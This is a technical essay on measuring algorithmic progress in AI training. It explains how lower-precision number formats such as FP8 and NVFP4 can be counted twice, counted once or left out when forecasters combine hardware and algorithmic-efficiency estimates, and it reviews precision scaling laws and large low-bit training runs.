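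"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" gives several reasons why its 44-fold estimate could be too low, including that it leaves out gains from lower-precision computation, better GPU utilisation and faster low-level code. The paper was the first well-known measurement of algorithmic progress, and it seems to regard the omitted precision gains as part of that progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a statistical model to published results for image classifiers. The model relates accuracy to FLOP, the number of training images and the year. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Part of the difference from Hernandez and Brown's estimate arises because Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as the target, which is low.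 In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time fell from 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy to under a month for 88%.

They also suggest that their method captures improvements in software libraries that make GPUs run faster, which Hernandez and Brown's might miss. This is doubtful, because they calculated most of their own compute figures from the models' designs, and a faster library does the same operations in less time. The suggestion would make sense for figures based on chip-time. If libraries improve while the analyst still assumes a utilisation of 0.3, a run that finishes sooner appears to have used fewer operations, and the difference looks like algorithmic progress. A move to lower precision that the analyst doesn't know about would have the same effect.

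### Ho and colleagues' model of language models

The estimate that forecasters of language models cite most often comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, on three standard collections of text. Their starting point is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data:

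loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, and A, B, α and β are constants. (In most versions of the fit, Ho and colleagues set E to zero, because their data couldn't pin it down.) To bring in algorithmic progress, they replace N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the year of publication, Y, counted from a reference year, Y₀:

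effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

If b is 0.7, for example, a developer needs about half as much training data each year to reach the same loss. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so algorithms alone make effective compute grow at a rate of a + b and double every (ln 2)/(a + b) years. Ho and colleagues' preferred version gives a doubling time of 6.1 months. Pooling the versions they tried gives 7.5 months, which they round to eight, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. Almost all of the gain in the preferred version comes through b, so later models appear to make better use of data.

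The formula contains no term for precision. Its only inputs from each training run are the parameters, data, date and loss. The effect of using fewer bits in a later run therefore depends on what the developer does with the faster arithmetic.

If the developer trains the same model on the same data and pays less, N and D stay the same. If the loss is also the same, the run looks like a 16-bit run from the same date, and measured algorithmic progress doesn't change.

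A developer who uses the savings to train on twice as much data doubles D. The model's loss falls, and the formula attributes the improvement to the extra data, so the gain counts as physical compute. For the period from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues multiply a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms by roughly a millionfold growth in physical compute to get 22 billion. Any extra operations that developers could run because of 16-bit arithmetic are counted in the growth in physical compute, not in the gain from algorithms.

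If the shorter numbers harm the model, its loss is higher than its size, data and date would predict. The fit can only put this down to the year, so algorithmic progress looks slower. Ho and colleagues' results imply that loss falls roughly as compute to the power of −1/20, which makes it possible to work out how much a given harm would matter:

| Increase in loss from lower precision | Extra compute needed to make up for it | Algorithmic progress lost, at one halving every eight months |
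|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5% | about 0.6 months |
| 1% | 22% | about 2.3 months |
| 2% | 49% | about 4.6 months |

The 5% penalty in the first row is about the largest that DeepSeek's tests of 8-bit training would suggest. Even with that penalty, the developer would save substantial time overall if 8-bit arithmetic nearly doubled the speed of the run. Ho and colleagues' method would count the penalty against algorithmic progress but leave out the time saved. The conversion from loss to compute is rough, because small changes in loss correspond to large changes in compute and the exponent varies from one scaling law to another.

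Precision probably had little effect on the eight-month figure. The data end in 2023, when most published language models had been trained in 32 or 16 bits, and Ho and colleagues excluded compressed models. Precision could have a larger effect on an update that included many 8-bit and 4-bit runs, particularly if developers accepted some loss of quality for speed.

### Testing innovations one at a time

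Ho and colleagues' method estimates total algorithmic progress but can't reliably show which innovations produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them through ablation experiments. In an ablation, researchers replace one component of a modern model with an older version, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs. Gundlach and colleagues used a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) each time, and compared the FLOP needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

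| Innovation | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalising the values before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| The AdamW method of adjusting parameters, compared with the older SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary encodings, a newer way to tell the model where each token stands | 1.44× |
| The SwiGLU activation function, compared with GeLU | 1.17× |
| A simpler form of normalisation, RMSNorm | 1.09× |
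| Newer schedules for changing the learning rate during training | less than 1.05× |

Multiplying these gains together doesn't reliably give their combined effect. When the researchers reversed four of the changes at once to recreate something like the 2017 Transformer, the individual results predicted a 3.55-fold difference in compute, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would probably run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together.

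Since the ablations explained so little of the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some innovations help large models more than small ones. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The Transformers improved faster as compute grew. The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training budget they assume for 2023, and credited the switch from LSTMs to Transformers with a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else together contributes a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

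That total depends on a very long extrapolation. If the difference between the two trends were a quarter larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. In all of these checks, a couple of large changes still accounted for most of the gain.

None of the experiments varied the number format, and the paper doesn't report which format the researchers used. They measured FLOP by running a profiler (a program that logs what the computer does) on one batch of data and scaling up to the whole run, which would give the same count in any format. They do point out that some advances, such as FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main steps, save time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. Lower precision belongs in the same group, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes both as "optimizations", which affect cost but not FLOP.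 The post's author, who claims no expertise, guesses that such improvements could be worth a factor of 20 over a crude first version on a fixed hardware set-up, but that figure covers much more than precision.

Gundlach and colleagues' total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. They suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, errors in their extrapolation or many small innovations could explain the gap. Faster low-precision arithmetic can't contribute to the gap because neither total includes it.

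An ablation would make lower precision look like a step backwards. Suppose the researchers trained their small Transformer in BF16 and again in FP8, on chips that support both, and the FP8 version needed 5% more operations to reach a loss of 5.3. By their definition, switching to FP8 would have a compute multiplier of 0.95, even if the FP8 run finished in little more than half the time.

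## When is a precision gain counted twice, once or not at all?

A forecaster can use a compute multiplier of 0.95 for a change that nearly halves training time and still get the right answer, provided the hardware figure includes the speed-up. But the multiplier and the hardware figure often come from different studies. Hernandez and Brown concluded that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, and *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on AI forecasting, treats algorithmic efficiency as independent of hardware. This is reasonable for most innovations, since a better way of adjusting a model's parameters helps on any chip. An 8-bit training method, however, saves time only on chips with fast 8-bit circuits.

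### Adding number format to the product

To check whether two figures fit together, one has to add the number format to the product of spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. This takes three quantities:

- h(p, t) is the number of operations a dollar buys in format p at time t.
- q(p) is the useful training that one operation in format p does, compared with one in a reference format. With BF16 as the reference, q(BF16) = 1. For the FP8 run that needs 5% more operations, q(FP8) is 1/1.05, or about 0.95.
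- g(t) is algorithmic efficiency at time t, with the format held fixed.

If p is the format that developers actually train in, then

effective compute = spending × h(p, t) × q(p) × g(t)

Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, argue that a FLOP is becoming an inconsistent unit, partly because chips use different number formats. Here, q converts between FLOPs in different formats.

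It also helps to separate the gain from the change of format from the gain from better chips. Let r be the speed of a chip in format p divided by its speed in BF16. The price of the chip is the same either way, so h(p, t) = r × h(BF16, t), and

effective compute = spending × h(BF16, t) × r × q(p) × g(t)

A switch from BF16 to format p therefore multiplies effective compute by r × q.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, measured both numbers. They trained a two-billion-parameter language model on RTX 5090s, which are NVIDIA consumer graphics cards. The card's peak rate in FP8 is twice its BF16 rate. But only 72% of the operations ran in FP8, and the rest stayed in BF16, so even at peak speed the speedup could be at most 1/(0.72/2 + 0.28) = 1.56. In a test at nearly the full model size, training sped up by a factor of 1.36. After a small deduction for rounding errors (q was 0.98),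 the net gain was about a third.

A forecaster who reads r = 2 off the specification sheet and assumes constant utilisation would overstate this gain by nearly half, without counting anything twice. Measuring utilisation against the same peak as price-performance avoids this error. Luo and colleagues weight the two peaks by the share of operations in each format, which gives a combined peak of 327 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 73% for the first phase of training. Measured against the BF16 peak, the same phase would have an impossible utilisation of 114%.

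### Why operation counts fit with the format in use

Suppose a developer once needed C₀ operations in BF16 to reach some level of performance, and now needs C₁ operations in format p. The two runs perform equally well, so they represent the same effective compute:

C₀ × g₀ = C₁ × q(p) × g₁

Rearranging gives the fall in operations that an analyst would measure:

C₀/C₁ = q(p) × g₁/g₀

An estimate of algorithmic progress from operation counts therefore measures q × g. The formula for effective compute multiplies this same product by operations per dollar in the format developers use, so the harm is counted once, through the operation count, and the speed-up once, through the hardware.

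Mixing precisions isn't an error in itself. An analyst can compare an old 16-bit run with a new 8-bit one, operation for operation, as Epoch AI's database does. A hardware series can also switch from 16 bits to 8, as long as it switches when developers do. An error arises when one factor in the product follows the change of format and the other assumes something different about it.

### Which pairings work

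Take a period of four years in which BF16 operations per dollar grow 1.3-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold a year. During this time developers halve the number of bits once, which doubles their speed and does no harm, so r = 2 and q = 1. Spending is constant. Effective compute then grows by

1.3⁴ × 3⁴ × 2 = 2.86 × 81 × 2 ≈ 463

The table shows what a forecaster would get by combining different kinds of estimate. Algorithmic progress is 81 when estimated from operation counts, and 162 when estimated from cost or time with the speed-up included.

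| Hardware series | Algorithmic estimate | Product | Precision gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format in use | Operation counts | 463 | Counted once |
| Fixed format | Operation counts | 231 | Omitted |
| Fixed format | Training time on one machine that supports both formats | 463 | Counted once |
| Format in use | Cost-based or time-based estimate that includes r | 925 | Counted twice |
| Lowest precision, before developers adopt it | Operation counts | 463, when the true figure is still 231 | Counted early, and again if someone books the later adoption as software progress |
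| Bit-operations | Operation counts in nominal FLOP | 231 | Omitted |
| Fixed format | What is left of a fall in cost after dividing by the same series | 463 | Counted once, but labelled as algorithmic |

**Omission.** The rates in the example appear in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which puts hardware progress at about 1.3-fold a year, citing Epoch AI, and algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year, citing Ho and colleagues. The hardware rate comes from a series that holds the number format fixed, and the algorithmic rate comes from operation counts, so neither includes gains from moving to lower-precision formats. The report uses these rates to argue that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware to detect the training of a model with given capabilities. In the example, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost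 $432,000 after four years if the precision gain is left out, and $216,000 if it is included.

If lower precision does some harm, the omission is slightly worse than it looks, because the operation count includes that harm while the hardware series leaves out the benefit.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how a precision gain could be counted twice. An AI company buys a new chip that supports shorter numbers, and its staff rework the training code until the model tolerates them. Training becomes 1.3 times cheaper. The staff may record a compute multiplier of 1.3, while an outside analyst sees that the new chips have a higher peak FLOP per dollar. If the analyst also records a gain of 1.3, multiplying the two gives 1.69 instead of 1.3.

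The post describes a similar problem with utilisation. A company adds chips, the network between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilisation drops from 60% to 40%. Engineers then raise it back to 60%. They could fairly call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but a forecaster who multiplies the number of chips by a constant utilisation has already counted it.

Raw dollar costs can cause a much bigger error than either of these. They also fall when chips improve, so multiplying that fall by any hardware trend counts both the chip improvements and the precision gain twice.

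**Time on one machine.** Contests that fix the hardware avoid that problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a set loss on eight H100s as fast as they can. Their times reflect better algorithms, better utilisation and lower precision, but not better chips, so the results should be paired with a fixed-format series. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a blog post by one of the researchers who worked on the ablation study by Gundlach and colleagues, used AI models to estimate how many operations each record-setting run needed. By its estimate, training became roughly 30 times faster between 2024 and 2026, and everything except the reduction in operations contributed a factor of about 1.1. Confusing time with operations would therefore make little difference to a forecast based on this contest.

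That result may not apply elsewhere because, according to the post, the starting code was already highly optimised. The gains a contest can measure also depend on its hardware. An A100 has no FP8 circuits, so a contest run on A100s would have shown no gain from FP8 training. Similarly, a contest run on H100s can't show the gain from fast 4-bit arithmetic.

A lowest-precision series counts the gain from a shorter format as soon as developers can buy a chip that supports it, which is too early if they still train in longer formats. Luo and colleagues estimate that a dollar spent on an RTX 5090 buys 2.4 × 10^18 operations in BF16, 4.9 × 10^18 in FP8 and 19.5 × 10^18 in FP4. They trained mostly in FP8, so a lowest-precision series would have overstated the operations their money could buy by a factor of at least four. If they later move to FP4, the hardware figure will become roughly right. But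 their training bill will also fall, and anyone who records this as software progress will count a gain that the hardware series included years before. If developers never train in FP4, the hardware figure will stay too high.

**Bit-operations.** Multiplying each operation by its bit width cancels the gain from shorter numbers when speed rises in proportion. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score in both formats. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 in bit-operations. By the chips' published speeds, the gain is about 130-fold if both run in 16 bits, and about 790-fold if the GB300 runs in 4 bits. Dividing 790 by four, because the numbers are a quarter as long, gives about 200. This is higher than 130 because the GB300 is six times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, not just the four times that bit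 width alone would give. A forecaster who combines bit-operations with nominal FLOP would miss a factor of four for a developer who had moved from 16 bits to 4.

Some analysts divide a fall in cost by the progress in hardware and count the residual as algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) does this for the cost of running finished models. Among open-weight models (which anyone can download), the price of reaching a given score on a test of hard science questions fell 4.6-fold a year, or 3.2-fold after adjusting for hardware. The hardware trend comes from Rahman's fixed-format series, so the 3.2-fold figure includes any savings from running models with fewer bits.

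Multiplying 3.2 by the same hardware figure gives back 4.6, which is the right total by construction, but the figure has to be exactly the same. Rahman's growth rate of 30% a year means dividing by 1.3, but the paper's adjustment treats it as a 30% fall in cost and in effect divides by 1.43. A forecaster who multiplies 3.2 by 1.3 gets 4.2 a year instead of 4.6, and a total about 30% too low after four years. Multiplying 3.2 by a series that follows the formats in use would count precision twice and make the total too high.

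### How much the error matters over time

In the example, effective compute grows about 4.6-fold a year, so a twofold gain equals a little over five months of growth. A forecaster who counts the precision gain twice expects each milestone about that much too early, and one who omits the gain expects each milestone about half a year too late.

A factor-of-two error equals fewer months of progress when growth is faster. It equals about three months if spending also triples every year, or if spending stays constant but software progress is 10-fold a year. The 10-fold figure is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

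The problem gets worse when the forecaster extrapolates. A single doubling spread over four years looks like growth of 2^(1/4), or 1.19-fold a year, and extending that rate adds another doubling every four years. The next table extends the example on the assumption that developers halve the bits once in the first four years and never again.

| Years | True growth | Gain omitted | Counted once, then extrapolated | Counted twice, then extrapolated |
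|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 463 | 231 | 463 | 925 |
| 8 | 107,000 | 53,500 | 214,000 | 856,000 |
| 12 | 24.8 million | 12.4 million | 99 million | 792 million |

The forecaster who omits the gain stays wrong by a factor of two. The error of the forecaster who counts it twice starts at a factor of two and grows to 8 after eight years and 32 after twelve. That forecaster predicts that effective compute will grow a millionfold in 8.1 years, when it would really take 9.6. Even the forecaster who counted correctly in the first four years ends up too high by a factor of four, because the forecast's annual rate still includes a gain that has stopped.

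If developers instead kept halving the bits every four years, the correct count would stay correct, and the error from omitting the gain would be the one that grows. The halving can't continue for long, since a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more. A forecast can allow for this by giving such gains a separate term with a limit. A 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI starts from the growth in GPU speed and adds a term for hardware specialisation, including the use of fewer bits, with an intended cap of a factor of 250.

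### Wrong totals and disputed credit

One can check the total for errors by multiplying the factors together and comparing the result with how much cheaper it has actually become to train a model of a given quality. If the two agree, no gain is missing or counted twice, though people may still disagree about how to divide the credit.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest language model of 2019. Training the original cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it for $672, 74 times cheaper than the upper figure. The post attributes a factor of about 11 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to needing fewer operations, which leaves a factor of 2.25 for higher utilisation and other gains that don't reduce the operation count.

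The hardware factor depends on a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, which is the chip's dense 8-bit rate (or its 16-bit rate with sparsity). The post compares this with a peak for Google's older TPU, which worked in 16 bits. If Karpathy trained in BF16, the relevant H100 peak is half as high. The hardware factor is then 5.5 and the remainder is 4.5:

11 × 3 × 2.25 ≈ 5.5 × 3 × 4.5 ≈ 74

Either split gives the correct total. But if someone took the 11 from one and the 4.5 from the other, they would get almost 150. Disagreements about credit are harmless until a forecaster combines factors from analysts who settled them differently. (The post warns that the underlying prices and its guess about GPT-2's training could be off by a factor of four, so the 2.25 itself is very uncertain.)

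More data wouldn't always settle who deserves the credit. The developers of AlexNet chose 32-bit arithmetic over 64-bit specifically to exploit a GPU, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026). The article gives these peak speeds, in trillions of FLOP/s:

| | 64-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Intel four-core processor | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| NVIDIA GTX 580 GPU | 0.20 | 1.6 |

Going from 64-bit arithmetic on the Intel chip to 32-bit on the GPU gives a 13-fold gain. As with Dally's energy figures for tensor cores, there is no unique way to divide this gain between the number format and the chip, because the split depends on which changes first. The shorter format accounts for a factor of 2 if the developers change the format first and a factor of 8 if they change the chip first.

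Analysts can still agree on a rule for dividing the joint gain. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Applied to the logarithms of these speeds, it credits shorter numbers with a factor of 4 and the GPU with a factor of 3.3. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. The shares always multiply to the total gain, but the rule is a convention and can't show what caused the gain.

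Pilz and colleagues count hardware support for lower-precision arithmetic as an improvement in price-performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also prefers to count the gain under hardware, because that is where an outsider would see it. Luo and colleagues list 8-bit training separately from cheaper hardware and a better optimiser. They warn against multiplying their figures for these gains, because each has its own baseline, and stress that the parts of their system depend on one another.

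The label matters when a forecaster expects one factor to grow without the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed stock of chips. One condition is that the "efficiency returns", which are proportional to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), which would fall below 1 if more than about 7% of the measured growth rate came from formats that need new chips. In the four-year example, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.6-fold a year when the precision gain is included, and precision accounts for 14% of that growth on a log scale. Some of the precision gain could still happen with a fixed stock of chips, because a company whose chips already support 4-bit arithmetic can learn to train with it without buying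 anything.

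## How much useful training does a lower-precision operation buy?

In the four-year example, halving the bits doubled training speed and did no harm, so r was 2 and q was 1. Real runs fall short of both values. When Luo and colleagues trained their small model mostly in 8 bits, q was 0.98, but training sped up by a factor of only 1.36. For larger models and 4-bit formats, the evidence comes from scaling laws fitted to many small runs and from a few large runs whose developers compared the loss with that of a higher-precision baseline.

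### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that a model trained with fewer bits behaves like a model with fewer parameters. They took the usual scaling law and replaced the number of parameters, N, with an effective number:

loss = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D^β

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

P is the number of bits, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The bracket is close to 1 when P is large and shrinks quickly when P is small. The bracket is cubed because three parts of the model were rounded (the weights, the activations and the values that attention stores for later use), and the three effects turned out to multiply together.

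They trained 465 language models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters and on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and varied the bits in each of the three parts from 3 to 12. They used integer formats and rounded only in the forward pass, so the fit leaves out any harm from rounding gradients.

To find the best precision, Kumar and colleagues assumed that training compute is proportional to N × D × P, so that an 8-bit operation counts as half of a 16-bit one. Adding 1% to the bits then takes as much compute as adding 1% to the parameters. At the best precision, both changes raise N_eff by the same amount, which happens when P is about 1.9 times γ. That condition doesn't depend on model size or the amount of data, so the best precision is the same for every compute budget. They put it at 7 to 8 bits, and got a similar answer when they trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters in floating-point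 formats from FP4 to FP32. They warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

An optimum of 7.5 bits implies that γ is about 3.9, which is enough to work out what the law says about each format:

| Bits | N_eff as a share of N | Speed relative to 16 bits, if cost follows bits | Useful training per second relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1× | 1× |
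| 8 | 66% | 2× | 1.4× |
| 4 | 26% | 4× | 1.1× |
| 2 | 6% | 8× | 0.5× |
| 1 | 1% | 16× | 0.2× |

In this law, q is a format's share of effective parameters divided by the share at 16 bits. It is about 0.69 for 8 bits and 0.27 for 4 bits. A developer would gain 40% by moving from 16 bits to 8, but would lose most of that gain by moving from 8 bits to 4.

These values turned out to be far too pessimistic. DeepSeek's tests of 8-bit training, published a month later, showed a loss of accuracy that about 5% more compute would make up, so q is about 0.95. Kumar and colleagues had stressed that the form of their law mattered more than the fitted numbers, and that changes to a model's design could close much of the gap.

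### An error that more training doesn't remove

Better training methods soon changed the optimal precision. *QuEST* (2025) introduced a method that remained stable even with 1-bit weights and activations. With this method, 4 bits gave the best trade-off, slightly ahead of 3 bits and clearly ahead of higher precisions. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that Kumar and colleagues' formula fits floating-point training poorly. It also found that at low precision, adding training data beyond a certain amount makes the model worse. That amount increases with larger models, more bits and smaller blocks of numbers sharing a scale factor.

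Researchers still disagree about what rounding does to a model. Some formulas treat it as shrinking the model's effective size, and others treat it as adding a separate error to the loss. According to *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), both kinds of formula are empirical fits, and no theory shows which is right. The difference matters for forecasts because a developer can make up for a smaller effective size with a bigger model, but can't remove a fixed error with more training.

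Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, include both effects. Their law, with one exponent renamed, is:

loss = (A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β)^c + ε_f + ε_b + E

The two ρ terms shrink the effective model size and effective amount of data. The two ε terms are rounding errors from the forward and backward passes, and they do not change with the size of the run.

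Kim and colleagues explain the fixed error with a single weight whose ideal value is 0.25 but which the computer must round to a whole number. The loss is the squared distance from 0.25, so the best rounded value is 0, with a loss of 1/16. Training adjusts a precise copy of the weight but calculates each adjustment at the rounded value. While the rounded value is 0, the adjustments push the copy up until it reaches 0.5 and rounds to 1. A larger adjustment then pushes it back down. However long training lasts, the rounded value is 1 a quarter of the time, so the average loss is 3/16, three times the best possible.

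They fitted the law to 375 runs of models with 280 to 910 million parameters, in BF16, the 8-bit format MXFP8 and NVFP4. On held-out runs, its squared error was 1.6 times smaller than that of an earlier law without the fixed terms for predictions of larger models, and 4.4 times smaller for predictions of longer training. On 84 runs of smaller models published by other researchers, it was up to 11 times smaller.

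If the fixed error is real, q falls as runs get larger. At large scale, extra compute reduces the loss only slowly, so making up for a fixed error takes a growing share of the budget. Kim and colleagues therefore predict that the best precision rises with compute, whereas Kumar and colleagues predicted that it stays constant. If NVFP4 runs three times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 runs 1.8 times as fast, 8 bits is best under Kim and colleagues' law for the forward pass above about 10^20 FLOP, and for both passes above about 5 × 10^22. Frontier runs are far above both thresholds, but the largest run in the fit used only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so the second threshold is an extrapolation by a factor of about 250.

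*Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that the gap between FP4 and BF16 narrowed as compute grew but didn't disappear. The gap could still include a fixed error, because the rest of it would shrink with scale either way. It is hard to tell from small runs whether the gap levels off above zero.

### Large runs in 8 and 4 bits

DeepSeek-V3 was the first well-known large model trained in FP8. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters per token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Delta-Matching* (2026) lists the parts that DeepSeek left at higher precision: the embeddings, the output layer, the attention operations, normalisation, and the gating that decides which parts of the network handle each token. DeepSeek never trained the full model in BF16 for comparison, so the accuracy figure comes from its two smaller test models.

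In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA ran a full comparison for 4-bit training, using a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5% in the last fifth, when NVIDIA lowered the learning rate. The NVFP4 model was trained on about 830 tokens per parameter, with no sign of a point beyond which more data made it worse.

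The recipe needed several precautions. NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, because training diverged (the loss rose and did not recover) when they all used FP4. It rounded gradients up or down at random, with probabilities that make the errors cancel on average. It also mixed groups of numbers together before rounding, so that a single very large value wouldn't dominate its block. NVIDIA found that switching from NVFP4 to BF16 for the final phase narrows the gap, so a developer can do most of the training in 4 bits and still end up close to the baseline.

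The largest documented 4-bit training run is also NVIDIA's. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, which NVIDIA trained on 20 trillion tokens. The training took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice DeepSeek-V3's total. NVIDIA kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers at higher precision, along with the attention projections, the embeddings and some other parts.

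A BF16 copy of such a run would have been very expensive. Instead, NVIDIA took the partly trained model at three points, switched everything to BF16, trained for another 74 billion tokens and compared the loss with that of the main run. The average gap was below 0.4%. This is a less demanding test than a full comparison, because the BF16 segments start from weights that NVFP4 training produced. The gap after the last switch, at 16 trillion tokens, is weak evidence because the loss was diverging in both formats.

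Training diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first divergence to a separate efficiency measure, summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. BF16 has so few digits that small contributions to the sum were lost. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second divergence. Switching from 4-bit to BF16 didn't help, which suggests that 4-bit rounding wasn't what kept the loss rising, though it doesn't rule out that rounding did damage earlier in the run. NVIDIA got past the problem by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate sooner, and it ended training early, at 20 trillion tokens.

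In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap with BF16 by combining techniques from several recipes. They trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for a dense 8-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.81% above for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. However, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when they used 4 bits in every layer. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so many smaller experiments on 4-bit training may have chosen the wrong recipe. *Quartet II* (2026), which supplied one of the techniques, reported gaps of 1.26% and 1.44% in its own tests.

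There are two ways to turn these gaps into values of q. The first uses the rule from Ho and colleagues' results that loss falls as compute to the power of −1/20, so closing a gap of one percentage point takes 22% more training. The second uses an NVIDIA experiment in which the MXFP4 format ended with a loss about 2.5% above BF16's, while NVFP4 ended 1.5% above. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, a difference of one percentage point. NVIDIA's figure is higher partly because the experiment kept the model the same size and only added data.

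| Run | Format | Loss gap | Baseline | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's test models | FP8 | under 0.25% | BF16 | 0.93–0.95 |
| NVIDIA, 12 billion parameters | NVFP4 | about 1.5% | FP8 | 0.63–0.74 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion | NVFP4 | under 1.2% | BF16 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 30 billion | NVFP4 | under 0.81% | BF16 | 0.78–0.85 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | NVFP4 | under 0.4% | BF16 segments | 0.88–0.92 |

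Where the gap is an upper limit, q could be higher than the table shows. q also depends on how performance is measured. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 version. It did slightly better than the FP8 version on mathematics and worse on coding, where it scored 56.7% against 59.5%. On most of these benchmarks, q would be close to 1, though benchmark scores are noisy enough to hide a small difference.

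Better recipes also raise q over time on the same chips. Agrusa and colleagues' 0.36-point improvement is equivalent to about 7% of compute under the 1/20 rule. This gain is ordinary algorithmic progress, unlike a gain in chip speed, and operation counts capture it.

### Why doubling the peak doesn't double training speed

On both Hopper, the H100's generation, and Blackwell, its successor, the 8-bit peak is twice the BF16 peak. According to Delta-Matching, which cites NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library, matrix multiplications alone run only about 1.7 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16 on Hopper. Attention and other operations that stay in BF16 don't speed up, so the gain for the whole run is smaller.

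Applying scale factors also takes up some of the time. An 8-bit format covers a narrow range of values, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale factor. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains that Hopper's FP8 instructions don't accept scale factors, so the software has to apply them separately. Blackwell's tensor cores apply them directly. Hopper also adds up FP8 products at limited precision, keeping 13 or 14 bits after the binary point, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to the chip's general-purpose FP32 circuits after every 128 elements.

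Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, reports measurements from a talk at NVIDIA's 2025 developer conference. On Hopper, DeepSeek's fine-grained method made training 38% faster than BF16, the smallest gain of the FP8 methods NVIDIA compared. On Blackwell, MXFP8 made training 50% to 60% faster. Methods that use one scale factor for a whole matrix are faster, but Lockwood notes that developers may have to switch to finer blocks if training becomes unstable.

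The gap between peak and actual speed is larger at 4 bits, where the peak is four or six times BF16's. Before each multiplication, the software has to find the largest values, calculate scale factors and round the numbers, and in the backward pass it may also have to mix them. These steps use a lot of memory traffic and little arithmetic, so faster tensor cores hardly speed them up. Quartet II found that the forward pass, which needs less of this preparation, came much closer to the speedup of the raw multiplication.

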